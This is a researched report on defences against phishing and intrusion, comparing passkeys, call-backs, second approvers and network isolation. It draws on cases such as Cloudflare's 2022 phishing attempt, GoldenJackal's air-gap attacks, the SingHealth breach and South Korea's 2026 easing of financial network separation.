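Google began requiring all employees to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. This is Google's own claim, and it covers only takeovers that someone reported or confirmed. A basic key sold for $20, so one for each employee would have cost about $1.7 million at retail, slightly less than Appalachian State lost to a single fraud.

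Google's *New research* (2019) describes a year-long study with two universities of the extra checks that the company made when a sign-in to an ordinary user's account looked suspicious:

| Extra check | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study, though people who chose keys in 2019 were probably more careful than most. The 96% for text messages depends on how phishers worked at the time, so it doesn't show that codes are nearly as good as keys. A code stops a fake page that collects only a password, but not one that also relays the code to the real site. The 96% should fall as more attackers relay codes.

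An attack on the internet company Cloudflare shows the difference. Cloudflare (2022) reports that on 20 July 2022 at least 76 employees received a text message within a single minute. The message linked to a copy of the company's login page, on a domain the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords. The page immediately relayed these to the attacker and then asked for a one-time code, but Cloudflare's staff used security keys, so they had no codes to enter. The attacker tried the stolen passwords on the real login page but could not log in without a key.

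Twilio, a communications company that the same attacker seems to have targeted, suffered a breach at about the same time. The two companies may have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, only about 4% of the known recipients at Cloudflare gave up their passwords. That would be an excellent result in a phishing exercise, but if Cloudflare had relied on one-time codes, those passwords would probably have been enough to let the attacker in.

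### How many organisations have switched

In April 2026, Britain's NCSC decided that passkeys were ready to recommend, after earlier wanting more progress from the industry. Its *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* recommends them wherever a service supports them, with two-step verification as the second choice. It classes every traditional second step as phishable, including codes from an app and approvals on a phone.

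Passkeys are now common, but they have mostly joined passwords and not replaced them. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the industry group that develops the technology, puts the number in active use at 5 billion. In its survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% said their organisation had deployed passkeys for staff or was deploying or testing them. But only 30% said that passkeys were the login their employees used most. In 57% of organisations it was still a password, either alone or with a code or phone approval. (The summary applies the 57% to organisations that have deployed passkeys, but the detailed results give it for everyone surveyed.)

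Websites have been slower to adopt passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, used an automated browser to look for passkey logins on the 100,000 most popular sites, from a list dated March 2025. They found passkeys on 20% of the top 100 sites but on only 6.9% of sites in the bottom half of the list. Many of the sites with passkeys supported them only indirectly, by letting people sign in through a company such as Google, and most still accepted passwords.

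An attacker can choose the weakest login that an account allows. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, found that attacks on passkeys themselves required the attacker to have malware on the victim's device or be physically near the victim. They rated two ways to bypass passkeys as easy. A fake page can claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for the password, or an attacker who has phished a password can log in and register their own passkey. Neither method works if the site requires the user's existing passkey.

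The second method lets the attacker use the defence to keep access, because the new passkey still works after the victim changes the password. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a kit that can do this. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (Sakimura, 2025) argues that the new American guidelines allow this, since they let someone add a strong login during a session that began with a weak one. A safer rule would require users to log in with their strongest existing method before adding another. After a break-in, the security team also needs to remove any passkey that the account's owner doesn't recognise.

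### What a verified domain or phone number proves

A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers that may send its email (SPF), and those servers can add a signature to each message that the receiving server can check (DKIM). DMARC tests whether the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender's visible address, and lets the owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail. If a supplier has set this up properly, a stranger will find it hard to send email from the supplier's exact domain.

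But the stranger can set up all three standards on a lookalike domain, such as the one in the Appalachian State fraud, and pass every check.

Passkeys protect against lookalike domains because the device compares the site's address with the one it stored earlier. A mail server has no record of which company the reader has in mind, so the reader has to check the sender's address. An organisation can keep a list of its suppliers' domains and flag payment requests from any other domain. This would have caught the lookalike domain, but not a message from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

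Signed caller identity has the same limits. Under a US scheme called STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call begins can attach a signed statement about the caller's right to use the displayed number. The highest grade means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to that number. The lowest means only that the company knows where the call entered its network, as with many foreign calls. Older equipment along the route can also drop the signature.

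This makes it harder to display a bank's number on a fraudulent call, but it doesn't identify the person speaking. A fraudster who rents a number in the normal way can get the highest grade for it.

### Calling back before changing the bank details

Staff can check a request that could move money by phoning the supposed sender on a number the organisation already has on file. This check, known as a call-back, would probably have stopped the fraud at Appalachian State.

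An email in the name of a real employee of Rodgers Builders asks the university to update the company's bank account. The clerk leaves the account on file unchanged and ignores any phone number in the email or the attached form. The clerk then calls the number in the university's contract with Rodgers and asks whether the company is changing banks. Someone in the builder's accounts office says no, so the next payment goes to the real builder. The clerk can then report the email, and Rodgers can warn its other customers.

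A call-back doesn't depend on the clerk noticing anything wrong with the email. Neither better writing nor a cloned voice would have helped the fraudsters, because they don't answer the builder's phone. A call-back could also have exposed the $1.6 million county fraud, in which the criminals wrote from the supplier's genuine mailbox. These conclusions rest on how the frauds worked, which is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but the mechanism is simple.

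When staff check a request, how they make contact with the requester matters more than what is said. Baltimore's staff spoke to a supposed finance chief about the new account, but it was the fraudster, who had called them. In the fraud on 146 government bodies, some recipients questioned the new details by email, and the criminals who controlled the mailbox answered. An attacker may also get the phone number on file changed first and ask to change the bank account weeks later, so a change of contact details also needs a call to the old number.

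Call-backs are cheap compared with the losses they can prevent. If each one takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the $1.9 million that Appalachian State lost would pay for about 330,000 of them. The university also had a few days between the email and its next payment, so a call needn't have delayed the payment.

### Second approvers and code words

Many organisations require a second person to approve large payments and changes to bank details. How much this helps depends on what the second person looks at. Suppose each approver misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a fraud gets past both one time in a hundred. But if the second approver reads the same email and sees that a colleague has already accepted it, the two will tend to miss the same frauds, and the share that get through could stay close to one in ten. The second approver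 adds more by making the call-back personally. The payment system should also block payment until both people have approved, so that nobody can skip the rule.

Families and small teams can agree on a code word to ask for when a caller who sounds familiar urgently asks for money. It costs nothing, and cloning someone's voice doesn't reveal it. But anyone who says the word to an impostor has given it away, as Motorola's staff did with the codes they read out to Mitnick. Hanging up and calling the person's usual number gives much the same protection without a secret to remember.

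### Letting people back into their accounts

A help desk has a harder problem, because callers who need a reset have usually lost what would prove who they are. Many desks ask personal questions instead. Google measured a similar method, which asked users for facts such as where they had last signed in. Protection against phishing fell as low as 10%, because an attacker can trick the victim into revealing the answers.

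A stronger reset procedure also relies on something arranged before the request. The help desk can call the number in the employee's personnel record, although this fails if the employee has lost that phone. It can call the employee's manager on a number it already has and ask the manager to confirm the request with the employee in person. For accounts with broad powers, it can require the employee to bring an identity document to an office. Giving everyone two security keys reduces the number of resets, since an employee who loses one can log in with the other.

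In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access after a lost passkey. Of those, 41% cited employees having more than one passkey or device, 40% cited a manager or colleague vouching for them, and 30% cited an outside identity service. The question was about restoring access for genuine employees, which a help desk could do by resetting any account on request, so the answers don't show whether these organisations would keep an impostor out.

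### When the login is genuine and the harm still happens

After login, a site checks the session token instead of the passkey. Malware on the user's computer can copy the token, which lets the thief use the account without logging in. ImperialViolet points out that a login really gives authority to the user's computer, so no login method helps if an attacker controls that computer. Sites can make a stolen token less useful by ending sessions sooner and asking for the passkey again before a sensitive action.

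An attacker can also ask for permission instead of a password. Services such as Microsoft 365 let people connect outside applications to their mail and files. The victim logs in to the real service with their own passkey, then sees a request to let the attacker's application read their mail. If the victim agrees, changing the password may not end the access, and someone has to withdraw the permission. Employers can prevent much of this by letting only administrators approve new applications.

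Other checks fail because people are tired or in a hurry. An attacker with a stolen password can send login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts logins in which the user only compares two codes and presses a button. The user must now transfer a code from one device to the other, which is hard to do absent-mindedly.

Nothing similar forces a clerk to call back when an urgent message arrives in the chief executive's name. Clerks are more likely to make the call if executives expect it for their own requests and don't complain when it delays a payment.

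Verification helps least when victims are who they say they are and want to pay. Someone who has spent weeks getting to know a romance-baiting scammer will log in with their own passkey and tell the bank that the payment is genuine. As White (2026) puts it in *Authentication does not equal authorization*, a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended.

Checks on the recipient are more likely to work. British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn them if the two differ. The warning could expose a scammer who poses as a builder but gives the details of a money mule's account. It helps much less when the victim trusts the scammer more than the bank, and a cryptocurrency address usually has no name to compare.

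### Time, exclusion and privacy

Passkeys can save time once they are working. Of the organisations that had begun introducing them, 45% told the FIDO Alliance that employees logged in faster. Most of the work is in setting passkeys up, replacing lost ones and adapting old systems. Call-backs need almost no setup, but every request takes a few minutes' work, and sometimes a wait until the supplier's office opens.

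Stricter checks also shut out some genuine users. In an experiment by Google, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when the company asked for it, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. Some people have no mobile coverage, and some share a computer with others on their shift. Among organisations with technical concerns about passkeys, 39% mentioned shared devices. Biometric systems can also reject genuine users, and NIST recommends that they do so less than 5% of the time.

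NIST requires an alternative for people who can't receive codes by phone, and another for those who can't or won't use biometrics. These alternatives are necessary, but an impostor can claim to need them too. A second security key or an in-person visit keeps the alternative strong. A few personal questions would let an impostor who can answer them bypass the main check.

The privacy objection is that stronger proof of identity gives companies more information and control. A pseudonymous blogger argues in *Passkeys are a trap. Do not use them* (The Hack, 2026) that passkeys let websites gradually restrict what people can do with their own logins. The blogger adds that no consumer advocacy groups belong to the FIDO Alliance.

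Passkeys give sites little help in tracking users. The device creates a separate key for each site, so two sites can't compare keys to discover that they have the same user, and a fingerprint used to unlock a passkey never leaves the device. The worry about control is better founded, because a feature called attestation lets a site demand proof of which model of device holds the key. An employer can use attestation to require the security keys it issued, but a public website could use it to turn away people with other devices. Most sites don't use it, according to ImperialViolet.

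The objection is stronger against help desks that collect passport scans or face recordings, because a thief could later use the files to impersonate those employees. Asking a manager to confirm the request avoids collecting them. When a login system uses biometrics, NIST requires it to compare a fresh sample each time and to treat the data as sensitive personal information.

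## Isolating systems from outside networks

Isolation cuts a system off from outside networks, whereas call-backs and passkeys leave an organisation's channels open and check what comes through them. It is one of the strongest defences against a remote attacker with little time or money. It does much less to protect the people who run the system, because strangers can still telephone them. South Korea, Japan and Singapore have each required isolation across a whole sector, and all three have since adjusted their approach.

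### Four degrees of isolation

An air gap is the strictest kind of isolation. The protected computers have no network connection, so data crosses only on physical media such as USB drives and discs. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) lists pipelines, power grids, voting systems and nuclear centrifuges among the things that air gaps protect.

A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, lets data flow in only one direction. It typically has a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A power station can use one to send readings to head office without letting an intruder there send commands back. An intelligence agency might point the gateway inwards, so that its secret network can take in outside material but nothing can leave. This protects the secrets, but a malicious file can still come in.

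Network separation is a looser form of isolation. Employees have one computer for internal work and another for the internet, and any file moved between them goes through a transfer system that scans it or rebuilds it without hidden code. The internal network usually keeps some other connections, such as those to branches and suppliers.

With remote browsing, employees use a single computer, but web pages open on a server elsewhere and employees see only a picture of them. Malicious code in a page runs on that server, which the organisation can wipe afterwards. Employees can still believe a fraudulent page and type a password into it, unless the system also blocks typing on unfamiliar sites.

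| Degree | What it blocks | How necessary data gets in | What a deceiver can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | All remote contact with the machine | Staff carry it in on drives or discs | Getting someone to carry in an infected drive |
| One-way gateway | All traffic in one direction | Through the gateway if it points inwards, otherwise on physical media | Sending a malicious file inwards, or asking staff for information |
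| Separate machines | Direct contact between the internet and internal computers | Through a system that checks files | Taking over the internet machine, or getting a bad file approved |
| Remote browsing | Web code running on the employee's computer | As pictures of pages, plus downloads that pass a check | Asking for a password or a payment |

The third column shows the weak point of every design. Even a computer that controls a pipeline occasionally needs software updates and new settings, so someone needs a way to bring them in.

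### What isolation takes away from an attacker

An attacker on the internet can try something, see the result and try again within seconds. Most of the tools that have made attacks cheaper depend on this quick feedback. If a machine has no outside connection, an AI agent such as ARTEX can't probe it remotely, and a stolen password is useless to anyone who can't physically reach it.

The attacker also has to find out what software the isolated machine runs without being able to scan it, write a program that will work there unattended, and then wait for a person to carry it in. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) says that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one. It also says that only advanced persistent threat groups, the skilled and patient teams that usually work for states,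 have so far developed sets of tools for doing it.

ESET's 2021 study found 17 such toolsets in about 15 years, compared with 22,000 breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. The comparison is crude, since far fewer systems are isolated and spies try not to be noticed. One of the 17, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Even if the true number of toolsets were many times higher, crossings would still be rare compared with ordinary intrusions.

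AI saves attackers the most work when they can repeat the same attack on thousands of targets, but attacking each isolated network requires separate research, an infected drive and a person who unknowingly carries it inside. AI can help with the research and with writing the malicious program, but it can't physically deliver the drive.

An air gap also hinders an attacker who has already crossed it, who still has to get stolen files back out. It protects less against sabotage, because a program with fixed instructions can do damage without a connection to its makers.

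### How attackers have crossed air gaps

All 17 toolsets in ESET's study used USB drives to move data in and out of isolated networks. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* adds that all of them targeted Windows computers. The study included only malicious programs whose parts work together to pass data between an isolated network and an attacker, so it left out simple infections that spread by USB drive.

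Many of these attacks began with ordinary social engineering. The attackers sent a spear phishing email to someone with an internet-connected computer and waited for someone to plug a USB drive into it. In other cases, an accomplice on site handled the drive. Because of the email attacks, ESET advises organisations to keep email off connected computers that might pass something to the isolated ones, or to open it only in a separate, protected environment.

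GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, shows how slow the work is. ESET describes the method that the group used against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where the company detected its tools in 2019 and again in 2021:

1. Someone at the embassy puts an infected drive into an isolated computer and clicks on what looks like a folder. It is a program, which installs itself and writes a description of the computer onto the drive.
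2. The drive goes back into an internet-connected computer, which sends the description to the attackers. Their server replies with further programs, which go onto the drive.
3. The drive returns to the isolated computer, where the new programs run without anyone clicking. They collect files and copy them to the drive.
4. The next time somebody uses the drive on the connected computer, the files go to the attackers.

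If embassy staff carried the drive to the isolated computer and back once a week, the attackers would not get their first stolen file until the second week. Correcting any mistake in their programs would take another week.

The first step depends on deceiving a person. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* says the program copied itself across as soon as the drive was plugged in, but ESET, which did the analysis, says the victim had to click. Setting the computer to block programs from being opened on removable drives would have stopped this version of the attack.

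Between May 2022 and March 2024, GoldenJackal used a second, more flexible set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country. According to TechRadar, its tools copied documents, images, encryption keys and the settings for private network connections. The keys and settings are especially useful to an attacker because they can give access to other systems, including ones the attacker can reach remotely.

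Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known program to cross an air gap. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges fail. Its main purpose was sabotage, but ESET describes all 17 toolsets as espionage tools and includes Stuxnet because it also collected information about engineering projects. Plans for isolating a power station should therefore cover both espionage and sabotage.

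ESET also advises organisations to remove or disable the USB ports they don't need, clean every drive before it goes into an isolated computer, and stop programs from running on removable media. These steps cost little compared with the air gap itself, and they would have disrupted most of the techniques in the study. They wouldn't necessarily stop an attack that used another route, which the study could have missed because it covered only toolsets that somebody had caught.

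Press coverage of air gaps often concentrates on the stranger ways to get data across them. *The Air-Gap Jumpers*, a 2018 presentation by Guri from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, shows how a computer can leak data through the noise of its fans, the blinking of its lights, its heat or the faint radio signal from its screen cable. These leaks have been shown in real experiments, so a site that guards very valuable secrets has reason to keep phones and cameras away from its computers.

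For most defenders, these channels matter much less than USB drives. Each channel needs malicious software already running on the isolated machine, as Guri states, and an attacker who got in on a USB drive can usually get data out the same way. The attacker also needs a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, and some channels are poor. Guri rates the heat channel's quality as low and describes it as suitable for an overnight attack. ESET found no evidence that any of the 17 toolsets used sound or electromagnetic signals.

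### The staff of an isolated system

Guri lists three ways to get malicious software into an isolated network: tampering with its supply chain, using a malicious insider, and deceiving an honest insider. His example of deception is an infected USB drive left in the car park of an American military base in the Middle East. Someone on the base plugged it into a laptop connected to US Central Command's network. The program, Agent.BTZ, spread to classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

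Outsiders can still reach the staff who use an air-gapped computer through their telephones, social media accounts and email on other machines. They can pose as a supplier's engineer, befriend staff over several weeks, or offer them a job. They can also apply for a job at the facility themselves. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Stuxnet, the most famous case of malware crossing an air gap, got into Natanz with the help of a man recruited by Dutch intelligence, who had set up a front company and posed as a mechanic.

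Language models make it easier to find and persuade a courier, whatever kind of computer that person uses at work, but the courier still has to do the carrying. A group that once had time to befriend one engineer could try fifty, though each additional approach gives someone else the chance to report it.

Isolation still limits what attackers gain from deceiving an employee. If the engineer's computer that let the attackers into Binance had been isolated from outside networks, they would have needed someone to bring in each new program and take out each result. Each extra request gives the employee another reason to become suspicious, particularly if site rules forbid such favours.

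But this advantage applies only when the attacker needs the computer. An engineer who knows how a plant works can describe it over dinner. Isolation would not have prevented the Appalachian State fraud either. If the university had kept its payment system on a computer with no internet connection, the clerk would have read the supposed builder's email on another machine and typed the new bank details into the isolated one, and the next payment would still have gone to the criminals.

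### Japan: records that staff had already copied

In May 2015, staff at the Japan Pension Service, which runs the country's public pensions, opened malicious files sent by email. In June the agency announced that intruders had taken about 1.25 million records. All contained names and pension numbers, and most also contained dates of birth.

The agency kept its pension database on a core system with no internet connection, but the intruders stole records without entering it. To make the data easier to work with, staff had used discs to copy extracts into shared folders on the office network, which was connected to the internet. The rules required a password on such files, but about 550,000 of the stolen records had none.

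The breach came just before Japan introduced a national identity number, and the government worried about the municipalities that would handle it. The interior ministry asked them to divide their systems into three networks. One was for work involving the identity number, such as tax and welfare. Another was for general administration and connected only to a closed government network. The third was for the internet. To move an email attachment from the internet network to the administrative one, staff had to use a process that removed anything that could run as a program. Most municipalities had made the change by 2017.

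The ministry reviewed the policy in 2020 and reported that security incidents had fallen sharply. Separation probably caused some of the drop, because it blocked the kind of attack that had hit the pension agency. But the municipalities had also begun sending their internet traffic through shared monitoring centres run by the prefectures, and nobody compared similar towns with and without separation.

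The review also found that separation had made work less efficient and that staff found it hard to use cloud services or work from home. The ministry then let municipalities put most of their office computers on the internet side if they added other protections. In 2024 it also approved letting computers on the administrative side connect directly to selected cloud services. It kept the strictest separation for work involving the identity number, where stolen data would do the most harm.

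### Singapore: the hospitals that were still connected

In 2016 Singapore announced that it would cut off web access on about 100,000 public servants' work computers by May 2017. They could still browse on separate devices. The measure didn't cover the public hospitals.

Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, intruders copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics, and records of the medicines given to about 160,000 of them, including the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. A committee of inquiry reported in January 2019 that the intruders had first infected a hospital computer in August 2017, probably by phishing. They spent the next ten months working their way towards the patient database, partly through servers at one hospital that still had a connection to it.

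The health ministry cut off web access on staff computers across the public hospitals within days of discovering how much data the intruders had taken. Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said this separation could and should have been in place already and would have disrupted the attack. He was defending a policy he had helped introduce, but the claim is plausible because the intruders controlled the infected computers over the internet for months. Without that connection, they would have needed another way to send instructions and retrieve the data.

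One of the inquiry's 16 recommendations was that the healthcare system adopt an internet access strategy to reduce its exposure to outside threats. Most of the others dealt with failures inside the network, including weak control of administrators' accounts, slow installation of updates, and staff who noticed suspicious activity but didn't recognise it as an attack or report it in time. The committee concluded that the attackers were skilled but their success was not inevitable. There were several chances to stop them after the first computer was infected, whether or not the hospitals had web access.

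Hospitals found full separation awkward because doctors and nurses use the web in their work, and the ministry warned patients to expect some longer waits. In 2019 the ministry began a trial of remote browsing at another hospital group to see whether staff could use the web again without exposing their computers to it. The wider government also became more willing to connect its systems to outside networks. In October 2018, three months after the breach became public, Lee announced that the government would move many of its less sensitive systems to commercial cloud services.

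### South Korea: loosening the rule during a wave of attacks

South Korea's rule for banks and other financial firms has lasted longest and now faces the most direct challenge. In 2013, a cyberattack paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters. The government responded by requiring financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet (Park 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). In practice, according to The Investor, firms physically separated the business networks with internet access from the systems that handle customer and transaction data.

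The first objections to the rule were about the tools that firms could not use. Asia Business Daily's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector* reports firms' complaints that separation made their work inefficient, hindered research and kept them from using new technology. Software companies were moving from programs that a bank could install on its own machines to cloud subscriptions, and most generative AI was available only over the internet. In August 2024 the regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), published a plan to loosen the rule. It chose to move gradually because firms had built all their other protections on the assumption that the network was closed.

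It started by letting individual firms apply for exceptions. By January 2026, 32 firms had permission to use 85 cloud programs, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). The regulator considered that enough experience to justify a general exemption, which took effect in April. The rule and its later changes look like this:

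| Date | What firms may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Use cloud software on internal networks for office work | No personal identification or credit data, advance screening of the software, a compliance check every six months |
| May 2026 | Use advanced AI and cloud security tools for defence | Open to 49 large firms that pass a review, for one year, and they must report what they find |
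| September 2026 | The same, with 15 more places | Open to 75 firms, including smaller ones and payment companies, with their own replacement controls |
| November 2026 | Expect a gradual end to the rule | A new security framework comes first, and the best-protected firms move first |

The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) sets out the April change. Its most important condition is the ban on personal data, which keeps the information thieves most want separated from outside networks, much as Japan did. Firms also have to control which computers and phones can use the software.

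The reasoning changed in May. Anthropic's Mythos model could find old software flaws that ordinary security programs missed, and could plan and carry out attacks by itself. Korean banks wanted to use similar models to search their own code before attackers did, but the best ones run in the cloud, which network separation cut off from the banks' internal systems. The Financial Services Commission accepted in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) that no firm could become immune to such attacks. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Firms to Use Generative AI on Internal Networks* reports that the commission's vice chairman, Kwon Dae-young, compared them to cold viruses, which people have to manage continuously because they can't keep them out altogether.

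Early results seemed to support the regulator. 도 (2026), in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, reports that in the first trials the models analysed millions of lines of code within hours and gave consistent results regardless of the security staff's skill. This summary came from the authorities themselves, and it omits how many of the flaws found were serious and how quickly the banks fixed them.

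The Financial Services Commission (FSC) announced the second round on 3 September in *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026). Firms needed assets of 2 trillion won and 300 staff, down from 10 trillion won and 1,000 staff in the first round. The FSC planned to choose the 15 firms in early October.

Before it could do so, attackers breached one financial firm after another. Shinhan Bank confirmed a breach on 30 September. According to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026), the intruders had entered a service used by loan recruiters and exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, probably using AI agents to search for weaknesses. By 3 November, Park writes, the authorities had received reports of 40 incidents at 37 firms. The attackers had exposed more than 473,000 records and stolen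 at least 1 billion won (about $737,000).

On 4 October the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, called for AI defences to be built quickly. Two days later the FSC postponed its choice of firms for the second round. 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*, point out that some of the victims, including Shinhan and Hana Bank, had taken part in the first round. Hana Bank lost the data of 89 customers. Woori Bank, which had also taken part, had seen attempted attacks but had no known leak.

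This is weak evidence against loosening the rule. The exemption let these banks use AI for security work, but it isn't why their loan recruitment sites were on the internet. Such sites have to be online for outside recruiters to use them. A senior official told 박 and 조 that the rule had little direct connection with the leaks.

Supporters of separation had a better argument. The attackers had reached recruitment sites and pages that staff used for convenience, but apparently not the core banking networks. Separation may well have contained the damage, or the attackers may have taken whatever was easiest and never tried to go further. The published reports don't show which happened.

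Several experts thought that the banks had neglected their peripheral systems. Kim Hwan-kuk of Kookmin University, interviewed in *AI 파고든 금융권 '약한 고리'* (임 and 성, 2026), compared a bank to a country that guards its main airport thoroughly but can't watch every small harbour. He thought that automated tools had quickly found old blind spots in many places at once, and he rejected the idea that AI had beaten strong defences.

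Some of these blind spots were systems linked to partner companies. Banks' security checks left them out or gave them little attention, according to 박 (2026) in *금융 연계 시스템 취약점 점검 자동화…관리 공백 줄여야*. Lee Gi-hyuk, a professor at Chung-Ang University, said that banks had failed to see partner-run systems as something they needed to manage. A separation rule can't protect a network properly if nobody knows everything attached to it.

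There was also a practical objection to the exemptions. *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"* (도, 2026) reports that the lawmaker Park Min-kyu told a parliamentary hearing on 8 October that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied in the first round. Exemptions lasted a year and the rules did not provide for extensions, so firms hesitated to pay for a system they might have to switch off. Park added that savings banks had an average of about six security staff. That makes it hard to replace network separation with constant checking. Keeping two networks apart is tedious, but a small team can understand the rule and check whether people follow it.

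The FSC went ahead despite the breaches. On 5 November Lee set up a task force to plan the end of the rule, with a proposal due by the first quarter of 2027. According to *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026), the task force will consider protecting data based on its importance, making chief executives more clearly responsible, and adopting "zero trust", in which a system checks users each time they ask for access, even if they are already inside the network. The FSC also intends to make the exemption for security AI permanent, which would address the complaint about the one-year limit.

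Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University, quoted by Park, favours keeping different levels of separation for different systems and judging each firm by its controls, without a fixed deadline. The regulator moved some way towards this position on 1 December, when it said it would lift the rule only for firms with advanced security (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*).

None of these reports describes attackers deceiving bank employees, so the Korean breaches mainly show how separation fared against automated probing. The Japanese and Singaporean cases, which began or probably began with deceptive emails, are better evidence about social engineering.

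### What isolation costs and where it pays

The most direct security drawback of isolation is that updates arrive late, because somebody has to carry them in. SecurityWeek notes that several of the 17 toolsets relied on flaws in old Windows components, and that antivirus programs on isolated machines may have been too out of date to recognise the attack. Isolation makes an unpatched flaw less dangerous, but if someone plugs in an infected drive, the machine may have no other defence.

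Isolation mainly takes tools away from people who work with outside information all day, such as doctors or bank analysts. In Korea it also affected security teams, who couldn't easily use the models that attackers were using. The strength of this argument against isolation depends on how many security flaws the models find. A bank could also keep its systems isolated and still use a cloud model by copying its code to a separate environment with no customer data and letting the model examine it there, though the code would then leave the bank's own systems.

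Employees who find the official way of moving files too slow make their own. The pension agency's staff copied records to the office network to do their work, and a rule about passwords didn't protect those records. Managers can easily miss this problem, because the database is still officially isolated even when a copy of it sits in a shared folder. Before tightening a rule, an organisation should find out how people move files and make the approved way quick enough that they will use it.

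Unrecorded connections do similar harm without anyone breaking a rule. A supplier's maintenance line or an old link between two servers may remain in place after everyone who knew its purpose has left. AI tools can help defenders look for such links, but attackers can also search for the exposed ones. An organisation that believes its systems are isolated has less reason to look.

The drawbacks of isolation are easiest to accept for systems that few people use, that seldom change, and that would cause great harm if an attacker took control. Examples include the controls of a power station and the keys to large cryptocurrency holdings. Isolation forces an attacker to work slowly on a single target, and the operator of such a system can realistically inspect every drive and know everyone who handles one.

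The case for isolation is much weaker for the work that most social engineering exploits. An accounts department has to read invoices from outside, a help desk has to answer calls from people who can't log in, and a recruiter has to talk to strangers. Isolating them would stop them from doing their jobs, though dividing the network internally can limit what an intruder reaches from their departments. Remote browsing is probably the most isolation they can use, and it won't stop a clerk from believing a false invoice.

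## Limiting the damage when a deception succeeds

Filters, training, verification and isolation all let some deceptions through. A small team might avoid being deceived for years through care and luck, but a large organisation almost certainly won't, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up across many people and many attempts.

### The chance that somebody clicks

If each of N people independently clicks on a message with probability p, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person clicks is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

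| Click rate | 10 people | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

The lower two rows are close to the click rates in Braunschweig for generic phishing and AI spear phishing. Training that cut the rate from 4% to 2% would be unusually successful, but the chance that at least one of 50 people clicks would still be 64%. To keep that chance below 5% among 500 people, an employer would need a click rate of about one in 10,000.

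The same formula applies to the steps between a click and a loss. If one person in ten clicks and one in ten of those gives up a password, 1% of people give up a password, and among 500 people at least one almost certainly will. Small organisations are safer only for a while, because attackers can try again. If each of ten people has a 1% chance of clicking on each attempt, the chance of at least one click over twelve monthly attempts is 70%.

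Independence means that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's. Real employees aren't fully independent. An early report can protect colleagues, and a badly chosen topic may fool no one, so the true chance that someone is fooled can be lower than the table shows. Copies of one AI agent are an extreme case. If 500 copies all react identically and a message has a 1% chance of fooling them, there is a 1% chance that it fools all 500 and a 99% chance that it fools none.

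Even with these corrections, a defence can't depend on every employee being right every time. A large organisation has to plan for an attacker who is already logged in as one of its staff.

### One stolen password in two organisations

Czybik and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend controls that make a compromised account less useful to an attacker. Their experiment didn't test these controls, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work.

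Suppose a purchasing clerk types her password into a fake page and the attacker gets into her account. A phishing-resistant login would probably have stopped this, but malware could have given the attacker her session instead. What happens next depends on the organisation:

| The attacker's next step | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Look for valuable files | The clerk's account opens every shared folder, including payroll | Her account opens only what purchasing staff need |
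| Run a program on her computer | The program runs | The computer runs only approved programs |
| Reach other machines | Her computer can connect to every server, and one holds an administrator's password | Her computer can connect only to email and the purchasing system |
| Copy records overnight | Nobody notices for weeks | Unusual downloads set off an alert |
| Come back tomorrow | The password still works | Security staff have ended her sessions and replaced her login |
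| Encrypt files and demand a ransom | The backups are on the same network, so the attacker encrypts them too | Staff restore the files from a separate copy |

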